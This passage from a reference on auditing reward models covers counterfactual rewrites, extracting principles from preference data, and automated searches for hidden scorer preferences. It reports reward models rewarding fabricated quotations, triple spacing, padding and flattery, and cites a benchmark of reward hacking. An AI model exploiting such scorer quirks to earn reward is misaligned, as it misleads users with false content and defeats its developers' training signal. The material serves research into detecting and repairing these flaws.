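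Wang and colleagues define their pairs as two rewrites of the same response. But most sampled responses lacked the trait, so to save money they used the unedited response as the side without it, which leaves their pairs open to this problem. They mainly guarded against it by using rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and accepting an effect only if it appeared with at least two of them. This protects against the quirks of one rewriter but not against habits that all three share, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that only the trait changes.

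A two-way test also guards against side effects of rewriting. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, take two responses and add the trait to the lower-scoring one, which should raise its score, then remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Suppose the rewriter also tidies each response, which adds 0.4 to its score. A trait with no effect would then pass the first half of the test and fail the second. A trait would pass both only if its own effect exceeded 0.4.

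Human judges can show whether people share a preference that an audit has found. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs for five traits, including list formatting, jargon and vagueness. It tested four reward models and three AI graders, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per trait. The scorers preferred the version with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs. But reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest figure for any trait, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. So a high win rate alone is not evidence of a fault. Human agreement is also a limited standard, because most of these judges were online workers on a task meant to take three or four minutes, and their choices are closer to momentary satisfaction than to longer-term benefit.

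### Explaining one comparison at a time

Mean differences and win rates describe a scorer's average behaviour. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single comparison and looks for edits that would reverse it. It uses a list of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model picks out the relevant words in the two responses, then rewrites around them to make the preferred response worse on that attribute or the rejected one better. The reward model then compares the edited response with the other original response. If its choice reverses, the edit is called a counterfactual, and if not, a semifactual.

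In one example, a user asks for advice on school exams. The preferred answer still scores higher than the rejected one when it is made vague, though its reward drops, but it scores lower when it is changed to encourage cheating. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons it reverses, which summarizes how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute.

The method can separate reward models that make the same choice for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared two that both favoured a response withholding private information about a phone number. The first reversed its choice when the rewriter made that response less appropriate, less assertive or less relevant, among other changes. The second reversed its choice only for edits to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. Benchmark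 accuracy would miss this difference because both models chose correctly. In another example, about betting on dog fights, the reward for the better response rose when the rewriter added disrespect towards the user or false information.

Flip rates depend on how close the original comparison was as well as on the trait's effect. A trait that adds 0.5 to the score reverses a comparison decided by 0.3 but not one decided by 2. Choices between long responses also seem harder to reverse with small edits. On a dataset whose responses ran to about 800 words, Jiang and colleagues found an edit to each of the two responses that reversed the choice on its own in 33% of comparisons, compared with 69% and 80% on two datasets of short responses.

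He and colleagues object that a fixed list of attributes may be too coarse and cannot reveal a preference for an attribute that isn't on it. In their test with one reward model, 21% of the contrastive explanations passed in both directions, compared with 44% to 48% of those from models they had trained to write explanations. They had used the results of the same two-way test to train those models, so the comparison favours their approach. Choosing the traits by hand is an advantage when testing the four conceptions, because the conceptions determine which traits matter. Jiang and colleagues designed their list for simple conversations and say that users can adapt it. An auditor of user benefit would replace most of it with traits such as praise, referral to a professional, and leaving the decision to the user.

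### The result depends on the prompts

Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting traits, including bold text, lists and emojis, on two sets of prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. On 64 synthetic prompts asking how to do everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists. Both results can be right, since lists suit step-by-step instructions better than they suit most answers.

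A broad average can hide such a preference. Suppose lists add 1.0 to the reward on how-to questions, which make up 5% of the prompts, and subtract 0.05 on all others. The mean effect is 0.05 × 1.0 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or nearly zero. The effect of traits connected with user benefit probably depends on the prompt at least as much. A scorer might reward a referral to a doctor when someone describes chest pain and penalize it when someone mentions a tiring week, so an average over both prompts would not show how it treats either one.

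An auditor should therefore choose prompts that suit the trait and report results for each kind of prompt. To test vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues chose research questions, which call for specific answers, so a preference for vague responses would clearly be a flaw. Dividing the prompts by kind leaves fewer pairs in each group and requires more tests.

### The sister example with numbers

In this invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a reward model favours responses that explain how to write a difficult message. She writes 200 prompts in which someone asks, for the third time in a week, for a ready-made reply to a sister, a landlord or a manager. For each prompt she makes a pair of responses, one with only the requested reply and one that adds an explanation of how to write it. The reward model scores the response with the explanation higher in 120 pairs, a win rate of 60%.

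The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 53% to 67%. If the reward model had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). These calculations treat the 200 pairs as independent. If the auditor had written only 20 prompts and made ten pairs from each, the pairs from one prompt would tend to give the same result. If they always did, she would in effect have 12 wins out of 20, and the interval would run from 39% to 78%.

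The p-value is also valid only if she tested a single trait. If she tested 20 traits that had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Her result becomes 0.006 × 20 = 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction is strict, so she may prefer to treat the 60% as tentative and test this one trait on the prompts she set aside. If the response with the explanation then wins 118 of 200 new pairs, the p-value is about 0.013, which needs no correction because she ran only one test.

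Wang and colleagues combine both safeguards. They select traits on one set of prompts, then test the 17 that remain on another. Each trait gets three p-values, one per rewriter. They double the second smallest to test whether at least two rewriters show the effect, then multiply by 17 to correct for the number of traits tested. A trait with p-values of 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.2 would get 2 × 0.0004 × 17, or about 0.014, and fail to meet their threshold of 0.01. This strict rule reduces the risk of reporting false preferences but misses some real ones.

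The pairs still differ in length. Adding two sentences of explanation might turn an 80-word reply into one of 115 words. RATE cannot correct for this, because the reply with the explanation is the longer one in every pair.

Length can also bias the result in either direction. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on maths problems, pairing wrong answers with correct ones that were either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded. The 60% may therefore overstate the preference for explanations in the older kind of model and understate it in the newer kind.

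The auditor can add a control response that contains the same message and two sentences that teach nothing, such as a remark on how hard these messages are to write. Suppose the reply with explanation beats this control in 104 of 200 pairs, or 52%, with an interval from 45% to 59%. She would then have no good evidence that the reward model favours explanation over other extra text. The control isn't neutral, because a sympathetic remark may raise the score and a dull one may count as padding. A second control could keep the explanation and shorten the message until the total length matches the reply alone, though this changes the message. If the explanation wins with both controls, length is an unlikely cause.

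If the 60% holds up after all this, it is evidence that neither momentary satisfaction nor giving what was asked fully describes what this reward model rewards on these prompts, since both predicted that it would choose the reply alone. The result only weakly supports longer-term goods and control, because a scorer that followed either would choose the explanation nearly every time, and this one chose the reply alone in 80 pairs.

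The 60% might also combine two patterns. If half the prompts concerned work and half concerned family, the explanation could have won 85 of 100 pairs about work and 35 of 100 about family. The reward model would then favour teaching people to write work messages but not family ones. If the auditor notices such a split only in the results, she should test it on new prompts, because a large enough set of results can be divided in some way that looks striking by chance.

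Even a win rate of 95% would not show whether the reward model favours longer-term goods or control, because either preference would produce the same winner for this pair. To distinguish them, she needs to compare the reply alone with the refusal. No small edit turns one into the other, so she would have to write several versions of each and match them for length and tone as far as possible. The comparison would still be less tightly controlled than the one for explanation.

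## Extracting the principles behind preference data

Counterfactual pairs can only test traits that an auditor has already thought of. An auditor who can obtain the preference data behind a reward model can also start from that data, because the labels record what raters chose before anyone fitted a model to them. But the labels don't include the raters' reasons, and a dataset can contain more than a hundred thousand labels. Researchers have developed two ways to summarize such data in ordinary language. One uses a language model to guess the reasons for individual choices, then checks the guesses against the rest of the data. The other finds recurring differences between paired responses and measures how each is related to the labels.

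### Guessing principles and testing them

In Constitutional AI, a language model chooses between responses according to written principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start with the choices and look for a short list of principles that would lead an AI grader to make the same ones. They judge a list by its agreement score:

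agreement = pairs where the grader, given the list, picks the rater's choice / all pairs.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Generate. A language model sees one pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. It does this for many pairs.
2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups principles whose numbers are close.
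3. Deduplicate. The procedure keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test. A language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant". Comparing these votes with the labels gives a count of correct and incorrect votes.
5. Filter. The procedure discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

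The 10% threshold can remove principles that matter to a small group of users. Suppose 4% of the prompts come from people in distress, and raters always prefer the reply that suggests calling a friend. The principle behind those choices would predict all of them correctly, but step 5 would still remove it. An auditor who cares about such users should lower the threshold or run the procedure on their prompts alone.

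An agreement score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with human judgments, GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as often without a list of principles as with one, presumably because its training had given it similar preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o alone agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With a list extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new reversed pairs. So the lists do carry information about the labels, but on ordinary data a high score may come mostly from the grader's own preferences.

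*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) shows that extracted principles can do little to improve a grader's agreement with human raters. On 500 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a grader given principles extracted by the original method agreed with the raters 60.65% of the time, compared with 56.6% for a grader given an irrelevant list, which included a preference for cats over dogs.

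Henneking and Beger also found that many principles fitted only the pair they came from. One was to favour the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles, kept the most central principle of each group instead of a random one, and in a second version generated principles from three similar pairs at a time. The second version raised agreement from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs with clearly different ratings. On the harmlessness data, where the two responses often differ only slightly, agreement rose only from 60.65% to 60.75%.

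The extracted principles can still reveal preferences that no developer would write into a specification. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses on two large datasets. Chatbot Arena's data come from a public site where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and PRISM collects conversations on values and controversial topics with raters from many countries. Where the principle applied, it matched the raters' choice 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched the raters' choice 58% of the time on PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena.

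The extracted principles correlate with the raters' choices. The raters may never have thought about length, and several different lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge.

### Finding recurring differences between responses

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach, starting from the responses and using the labels only at the end.

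The method first computes an embedding of each response, a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one from the other. People can't interpret the resulting numbers, so a sparse autoencoder, trained separately on each dataset, re-expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A feature is positive if response A shows the trait more, negative if response B does, and zero if the trait doesn't distinguish them. Movva and colleagues chose these small numbers of features because larger ones produced more redundant features and hardly improved predictions.

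GPT-5 then names each feature by reading five pairs on which the feature is strong and describing what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". To check the name, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each pair fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the label:

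P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γd)).

Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in length between the responses, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. If β is positive, raters tended to choose the response with more of the trait, after allowing for length. To make the size of the effect easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues report how much A's predicted chance of winning changes from pairs where B shows the trait more to pairs where A does. They shuffled the order of the responses, so a change of +10 percentage points corresponds to a win rate of about 55% for the response with the trait, and a change of −30 points to about 35%.

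The regression controls only for length, so it shares the weakness of the naive comparisons that Reber and colleagues criticized. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this but add that a reward model can learn an association between a trait and the labels even if the trait did not cause the choices.

They used AUC to test how much of the raters' behaviour the features capture. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pair that response A won above one that it lost, and guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data, so they recovered about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena but 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. On HH-RLHF, the features could easily miss a preference that matters for user benefit.

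Some raters also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The regression method found 43 of 50 features with a statistically significant relation to the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. It also found a strong dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

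### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues describe preference data as the product of three stages:

P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(label, given the responses and the prompt).

The first two stages determine the measurable preferences, which are the traits that differ between paired responses often enough for labels to reveal a preference. The third stage identifies the expressed preferences, which are the traits that predict which response raters chose. A preference must be measurable in a dataset to be expressed there.

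In the sister example, suppose every pair in a dataset offers two ready-made messages and no response explains how to write one. The labels would be the same whether raters strongly preferred an explanation or strongly disliked it. Likewise, if no two responses differ in how much they encourage dependence on the assistant, the data contains no evidence of whether raters mind it, and a reward model trained on that data has to extrapolate.

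The gap seems to be real, since none of the 160 named features that Movva and colleagues list across seven datasets describes encouraging or discouraging reliance on the assistant. Some pairs of responses may still differ in this way, because 32 features per dataset can only cover the more common differences. But it is not one of the main differences that raters could judge.

The principles that can be extracted from preference data depend largely on how developers generate the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset on differences in people's values, gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these responses differ in content, such as whether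 they recommend budget or luxury options.

Finding the measurable preferences requires no labels, so a developer can do it before paying raters. If none of these preferences concerns dependence, the developer can write responses that vary in how much they encourage it and add them to the data. The method cannot capture how a trait's value depends on the user's situation, because it fits one coefficient to each feature and represents responses without the prompt. Adding the prompt did not consistently improve predictions. A ready-made reply therefore counts the same on a user's first request as on their third.

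### What the labels show about user benefit

Four of the reported preferences are relevant to the conceptions of user benefit. The table shows the change in win rate for each preference and whether each conception predicts it.

| Trait and dataset | Change | Momentary satisfaction | Giving what was asked | Longer-term goods | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request (Chatbot Arena) | −31 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the request | Mostly |
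| Gives actionable steps over mindset advice (Community Alignment) | +17 | Unclear | Yes, for practical requests | Unclear | Yes |
| Is optimistic and omits critique (Community Alignment) | +12 | Yes | No prediction | No, the reverse | No, the reverse |
| Offers anecdotes or encouragement over guidance (Reddit) | +10 | Yes | No, if guidance was asked for | Mostly the reverse | No, the reverse |

The largest effect, a dislike of refusals, is the least useful for telling the conceptions apart, because a refusal usually displeases the user, leaves the request unmet and takes a decision away from the user. In the clearest cases, one model declined to write sexual or degrading stories, the other wrote them, and visitors nearly always chose the story. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its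 accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other scores barely changed. So the reward model had learned the dislike of refusals from the labels, and editing a limited number of them weakened it.

The preference for actionable steps fits nearly every conception of user benefit. Someone who asks how to prepare for an interview, for example, is likely to be better served by a plan than by thoughts on confidence. The preference would work against longer-term goods only on prompts where the user's way of thinking was the real problem, and the average doesn't separate out those prompts.

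The preference for optimistic responses is only weak evidence that raters rewarded momentary satisfaction. The losing responses contained "social and systemic critique", which isn't the same as honest criticism of the user's plan. Raters in the same dataset also disfavoured responses that emphasized sustainability, by 34 points, though 75% of them placed themselves at the political centre or left. Reading the pairs suggested this was because the model had been prompted to display diverse values and sometimes displayed one where it didn't belong. When one user wanted ideas for formal clothes, for example, the losing response recommended thrift shops for the planet's sake. The optimistic responses may have won because they stayed on the subject. An auditor could check this with counterfactual pairs about plans that have a real flaw, where only one response mentions the flaw.

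The same doubt applies to several smaller results that would otherwise be worrying. In Community Alignment, responses gained 20 points for not emphasizing community or social ties, lost 10 for prioritizing well-being and relaxation, and lost 6 for prioritizing education. A reward model can't be relied on to learn that these topics were merely out of place. If it learns a general dislike of mentioning friends or family, it will penalize responses that follow OpenAI's instruction to respect users' real-world ties in the conversations where that instruction matters.

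The trait closest to the control conception hardly affected the labels. Making an answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances, instead of giving a definite recommendation, raised the win rate by 1 point. Raters may have been indifferent, or some may have liked it and others disliked it.

The Reddit labels come from upvotes. Movva and colleagues kept pairs in which one comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Upvotes measure the approval of the thread's readers, who may not include the person asking for help. A preference for encouragement in this data is therefore weak evidence about what satisfies a user, let alone what benefits one. The same dataset shows a 7-point preference for general advice over personal anecdotes.

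Developers often train on several datasets whose preferences can conflict. Reddit readers favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured them. A reward model trained on both may learn to flatter, to warn, or to do neither consistently, depending on the proportions of the two datasets. Raters within a dataset also differ. Community Alignment raters as a group strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and the preference for well-being content varied with gender.

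### Why a list of principles is not a scoring rule

Suppose an auditor extracts three principles from data about difficult messages: prefer the shorter response, prefer the response that does only what the user asked, and prefer the response that teaches a skill. Given a choice between the reply alone and the reply with an explanation, a majority vote of the principles selects the reply alone. If the teaching principle was the most accurate on past pairs, a rule that follows the most accurate principle selects the reply with an explanation. The two rules use the same principles but imply different conceptions of user benefit.

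Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including Findeis, make this objection to Inverse Constitutional AI in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They separate three steps that the original procedure left to a language model: proposing principles, applying each one to each pair, and combining the results into a choice. They then vary one step at a time, using three datasets and six language models.

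Using the same principles, Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote over the principles. The two methods chose the same response in only 73% of pairs. The language model matched the raters more often, 64.5% of the time against 60.7%, but Clifford and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the list. A language model can decide which principles matter, supply missing ones and settle conflicts by its own preferences. Part of its accuracy therefore comes from criteria that aren't on the list.

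The rule is hard to write down in a readable form, even as a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree reproducing a majority vote over d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, or 16,384 for 29 principles. The decisions of trees small enough to read tend to depend on only a few principles.

Different language models also apply the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured in 72% of cases. A single model asked twice gave matching answers in about 81% of cases, so noise explains only part of the disagreement between models.

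The models also propose different principles. Clifford and colleagues ran the procedure on PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and with GPT-4o mini. The two lists predicted the raters' choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included practical advice on cash flow and inviting the user to say more. An auditor who saw only DeepSeek's list might conclude that raters wanted emotional support, while one who saw only GPT-4o mini's might conclude that they wanted practical help and a longer conversation.

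Clifford and colleagues tried to reduce these problems with a revised procedure, ICAI+. It tests principles on a small sample, drops the weak ones early, and has the language model rewrite borderline ones after seeing where they succeeded and failed. Many of the rewritten principles contain their own exceptions, such as preferring specific detail unless the user asked for brevity, which leaves less for the combining step to decide. With ICAI+, majority vote matched the raters nearly as often as the language model did (64.6% against 65.5%), and majority vote and the language model agreed with each other in 78% of pairs. Agreement between different models on what a principle favours rose only from 72% to 73%.

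The regression in Movva and colleagues avoids part of the objection because it gives each feature a numerical weight, so anyone can compute the prediction without a language model. The objection still applies to the feature names, which GPT-5 wrote and GPT-5 mini checked. An auditor who wants to rely on a feature such as "frames things optimistically" should have a model from another developer repeat the check, and should read some of the pairs. For either method, a claim about raters' conception of user benefit deserves more trust if it still holds with a different language model and a different combining rule.

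Sodhi and colleagues face a similar problem when they search for a rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices, because some of the judgment comes from the AI grader that applies the rubric.

### When the reward model departs from its data

Even with a perfect account of the labels, we would not know for certain what a reward model rewards. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF with two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one before training on those pairs and one after. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response for 19 features, including the two the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and estimated how much each feature added to the reward score.

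Training taught the reward model much of what its developers intended. Before training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features, and afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Yet in 26% of the pairs, all of which it had seen in training, the trained model scored the response that the rater had rejected higher than the one the rater had chosen. In 18% of pairs, the model disagreed with the rater both before and after training. In the other 8%, it agreed with the rater before training and disagreed afterwards.

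Some of that 26% is unavoidable, because some labels are noisy and a reward model has to contradict the minority wherever raters disagree about otherwise similar pairs. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell the responses apart either when they read pairs. In the terms of Movva and colleagues, most pairs could barely measure preferences for helpfulness or harmlessness, which the dataset was meant to teach.

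Other disagreements may reflect questionable labels. When GPT-4 Turbo judged one response better, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Two separately trained models thus tended to reject the same human choices. Either those choices were mistaken by the standard of helpfulness and harmlessness, or the models share a preference that the raters lacked. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, so an auditor would benefit from reading such pairs individually.

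The reward model's choices also shifted with tone. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only changes in how positive the text sounded significantly raised the odds of a new disagreement, by about 12% to 13%.

These figures come from reward models with 435 million parameters, very small by current standards, and the proportions may well differ for a larger model. Revel and colleagues also warn that some of GPT-4 Turbo's markings may be unstable. To find out whether a preference carried over from the labels to the reward model, an auditor can write counterfactual pairs for it and score them with the model. If raters favoured uncritical optimism but the reward model doesn't, the developer has no reason to relabel the data to correct for it. If the reward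 model favours it but the raters didn't, relabelling won't help either, and the cause probably lies in the model's earlier training or in traits that happened to accompany optimism in the data.

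## Searching a reward model for preferences nobody thought to test

Counterfactual pairs and principles extracted from preference data would not have led an auditor to ask whether a reward model gives higher scores to text with extra spaces between words. Researchers have recently built three methods that search the reward model for such preferences. In all three, a language model proposes in ordinary words what the reward model rewards, and the researchers check the proposals against further scores. One method looks for traits that score higher across a whole topic, another explains single comparisons, and the third tries to recover a complete rubric.

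### An evolutionary search

Wang and colleagues search one topic at a time, such as requests for medical advice. Six open language models write responses to prompts on that topic, and the reward model scores them. The search then has five steps.

1. Propose. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and names traits that separate the two ends. The researchers reverse the scores first, so the responses that the reward model liked best look like the worst ones. This primes the language model to describe their faults. After merging near-duplicates, the search starts with 64 traits.
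2. Test. The search builds counterfactual pairs for each trait on a small batch of prompts and measures the mean reward difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, then judges the pairs, which gives a second win rate for each trait. Calls to this judge are the main expense, so the search first drops up to 40% of the traits, those with the weakest effect on the reward.
3. Select. The search keeps 16 traits, starting with those that no other trait beats on both measures at once, meaning a larger gain in reward and a lower win rate with the judge.
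4. Mutate. A language model reads each survivor's earlier results and writes four variations on it. These join their parents, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. After five rounds, ten traits remain.
5. Validate. The researchers test the finalists on fresh prompts with three rewriters and the strict correction for multiple tests.

In the audit of Skywork-V2-8B, 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached the last step. Ten passed both tests, meaning that the trait raised the reward and the judge preferred the response without it. Three others raised the reward, but the judge showed no clear preference against them. One of these was ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!". For two more, the judge preferred the response without the trait, but the gain in reward was not confirmed. The last two failed both tests. The measured gain could depend on which rewriter made the edits. Long, multi-sentence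 bullet points in TikTok ideas appeared to add 6.4 points with one rewriter, but only 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two.

On questions about politics, the search found that putting three spaces between words raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the spaced version in 2% of pairs. Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spacing on all 20 topics. It added 2.4 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed and 1.1 when they wanted medical advice, but it subtracted 3.7 from workplace emails and 2.3 from explanations of scientific concepts. The average effect over the 20 topics was about 0.07 points, so an auditor who tested triple spacing on a general set of prompts would probably have found nothing. No conception of user benefit predicts this pattern, and its cause is unknown.

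The invented details have more to do with user benefit. On questions about plausible events that never happened, adding made-up content raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the version with it in only 15.6% of pairs. Wang and colleagues had told the rewriters not to change whether the response complied or refused, so a general bias against refusals is an unlikely explanation. A related candidate, a short unsourced quotation from a named official, added 1.1 to 1.3 points. In one pair, the original response said it had no information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added that an editor called Jane Doe had said "That's false." A user who cannot check the quotation may well be happier with the rewrite, so a reward model that tracked momentary satisfaction would prefer it, whereas one that tracked longer-term goods would prefer the original because the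 rewrite leaves the user with a false belief.

Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds improve the search by comparing their five-round search with a three-round version and a single large batch of proposals. Each version tested 320 traits per topic. Five rounds did best and the single batch did worst, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any traits to compare. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

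They also planted preferences to test whether the proposal step would find them. They altered an ordinary reward model's scores to favour a known trait, such as opening with "Sure" or using lists, and altered a second copy's scores to penalise the same trait, as a stand-in for the judge. The language model proposed the right trait even when random noise was much larger than the effect. Its success depended much more on how common the trait was than on the noise, and was highest when the sample had a fair share of responses both with and without the trait.

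The search therefore has the same blind spot as preference data. If the six models never explain how to write a difficult message, the first step can't propose that trait, and it could only appear later as a mutation of another trait. An auditor could reduce the problem by instructing some of the models to write responses that teach, that disagree, or that leave the decision to the user. That would bring back some of the guessing the search is supposed to avoid, but the auditor would only make those traits available to the search without choosing which ones to test.

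### Explaining one comparison and testing the explanation

He and colleagues train a small language model, RewardExplainer, to explain why a particular reward model scored one response higher than the other in a single comparison. Each explanation names a trait and has to pass the two-way test described earlier, with one edit that adds the trait and one that removes it.

Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 comparisons, and the small model learns to imitate them. In the second, the small model proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 new comparisons. Another language model finds the phrases that show the trait each explanation names, discards any explanation that doesn't separate the two responses, and edits around those phrases. The researchers rescore the edited responses to test the remaining explanations, then train the small model to prefer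 those that passed to those that failed. Both stages take a few hours in total on one graphics processor. The finished model can explain a new comparison without editing the responses, although a careful auditor would still test its explanations.

The table shows the share of explanations that passed in both directions. The test used 300 comparisons that the small model, Qwen3-4B, had not seen, with three explanations for each.

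| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method of Jiang and colleagues | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Small model, after imitating GPT-4o | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Small model, after training on test results | 48% | 41% | 43% |

Learning from the test results helped, but more than half of the best explanations still failed, even though each half of the test counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, an explanation would pass each half about 50% of the time and both halves about 25% of the time, so some of the 48% that passed probably did so by luck.

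Another of the researchers' measures helps show why some explanations failed the editing test. They gave a language model an explanation and the two responses, and asked which response fitted the explanation better. For the best small model on FsfairX, the answer matched the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, while 48% of explanations passed the editing test. Most explanations described a real difference between the responses, but in many cases changing that difference did not move the score as predicted. For example, if a reward model prefers the warm reply to the user from the beginning of this reference who asks whether to quit a job, "it acknowledges the user's feelings" may describe that reply accurately even though the score depends on its length or its numbered steps.

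An explanation can fail the test even if the reward model responds to the trait. The edit may have been clumsy, or the trait may count only in combination with something else, as when clear steps raise the score of a correct answer but not a wrong one. Still, the failure rates are too high to treat an explanation as evidence just because it sounds right. GPT-4o's explanations failed nearly two times out of three, and an auditor who asked a chatbot why a reward model preferred a response could expect a similar failure rate.

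To identify RM-Mistral's general preferences, He and colleagues grouped the explanations for 100 of its comparisons into 15 patterns. Several concern user benefit. RM-Mistral tends to favour friendly, validating language, concrete next steps, warnings about health or legal risks, and replies that point out false premises. Validation and correction conflict when a user has a false belief, and the list doesn't show which preference is stronger because it gives no effect sizes. To find out, an auditor would have to write one reply that validates the belief and one that corrects it, then score both.

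They also used the method to repair reward models. They took 50 comparisons by RM-Mistral and kept the explanations that passed the two-way test in cases where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 reduced these to six suspect traits, including padding, prestigious vocabulary, restating the user's own details, and more forceful wording. They then added such traits to responses that people had rejected and retrained the reward model to keep ranking those responses lower. They repeated this for all three reward models, finding traits separately for each. Overall scores rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to responses that earn high scores without deserving them. Scores in its sycophancy category rose by only 3.8 and 1.0 points for the first two models and fell by 2.4 for the third. Flattery may be harder to remove than padding because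 the people who label responses often favor it too.

### Recovering a whole rubric

Neither of these methods produces a complete account of what a reward model rewards. Sodhi and colleagues attempt one with their rubric search, which they call Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, or ARGO. For a prompt x and responses y1 and y2, it looks for the rubric that minimizes

average over comparisons of KL( P_RM(y1 over y2 | x), P_grader(y1 over y2 | x, rubric) ).

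KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the reward model gives y1 a probability p of winning and the grader gives it q, then

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The reward model in the job example gave the warm reply an 82% chance of winning. A rubric that leads the grader to 75% has a divergence of about 0.014, while one that leads it to 40% has a divergence of about 0.37. Because the divergence compares probabilities, close calls have little effect on it. If the reward model gives 52% and the grader 48%, their predicted winners differ, but the divergence is only 0.003.

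The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a way of combining them into a score.
2. A fixed reasoning model grades the training comparisons with each rubric, and its agreement with the reward model becomes the rubric's own score.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The procedure rewrites the language model's prompt to include feedback on which earlier attempts worked.

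Sodhi and colleagues ran the search on the two reward models described earlier, one for ordinary users and one for experts on OpenAI's policies. Both rubrics begin with answering the request but differ after that.

| | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Second category | Concrete deliverables, such as code, lists, names or steps | Factual and technical accuracy |
| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight | Second of six |
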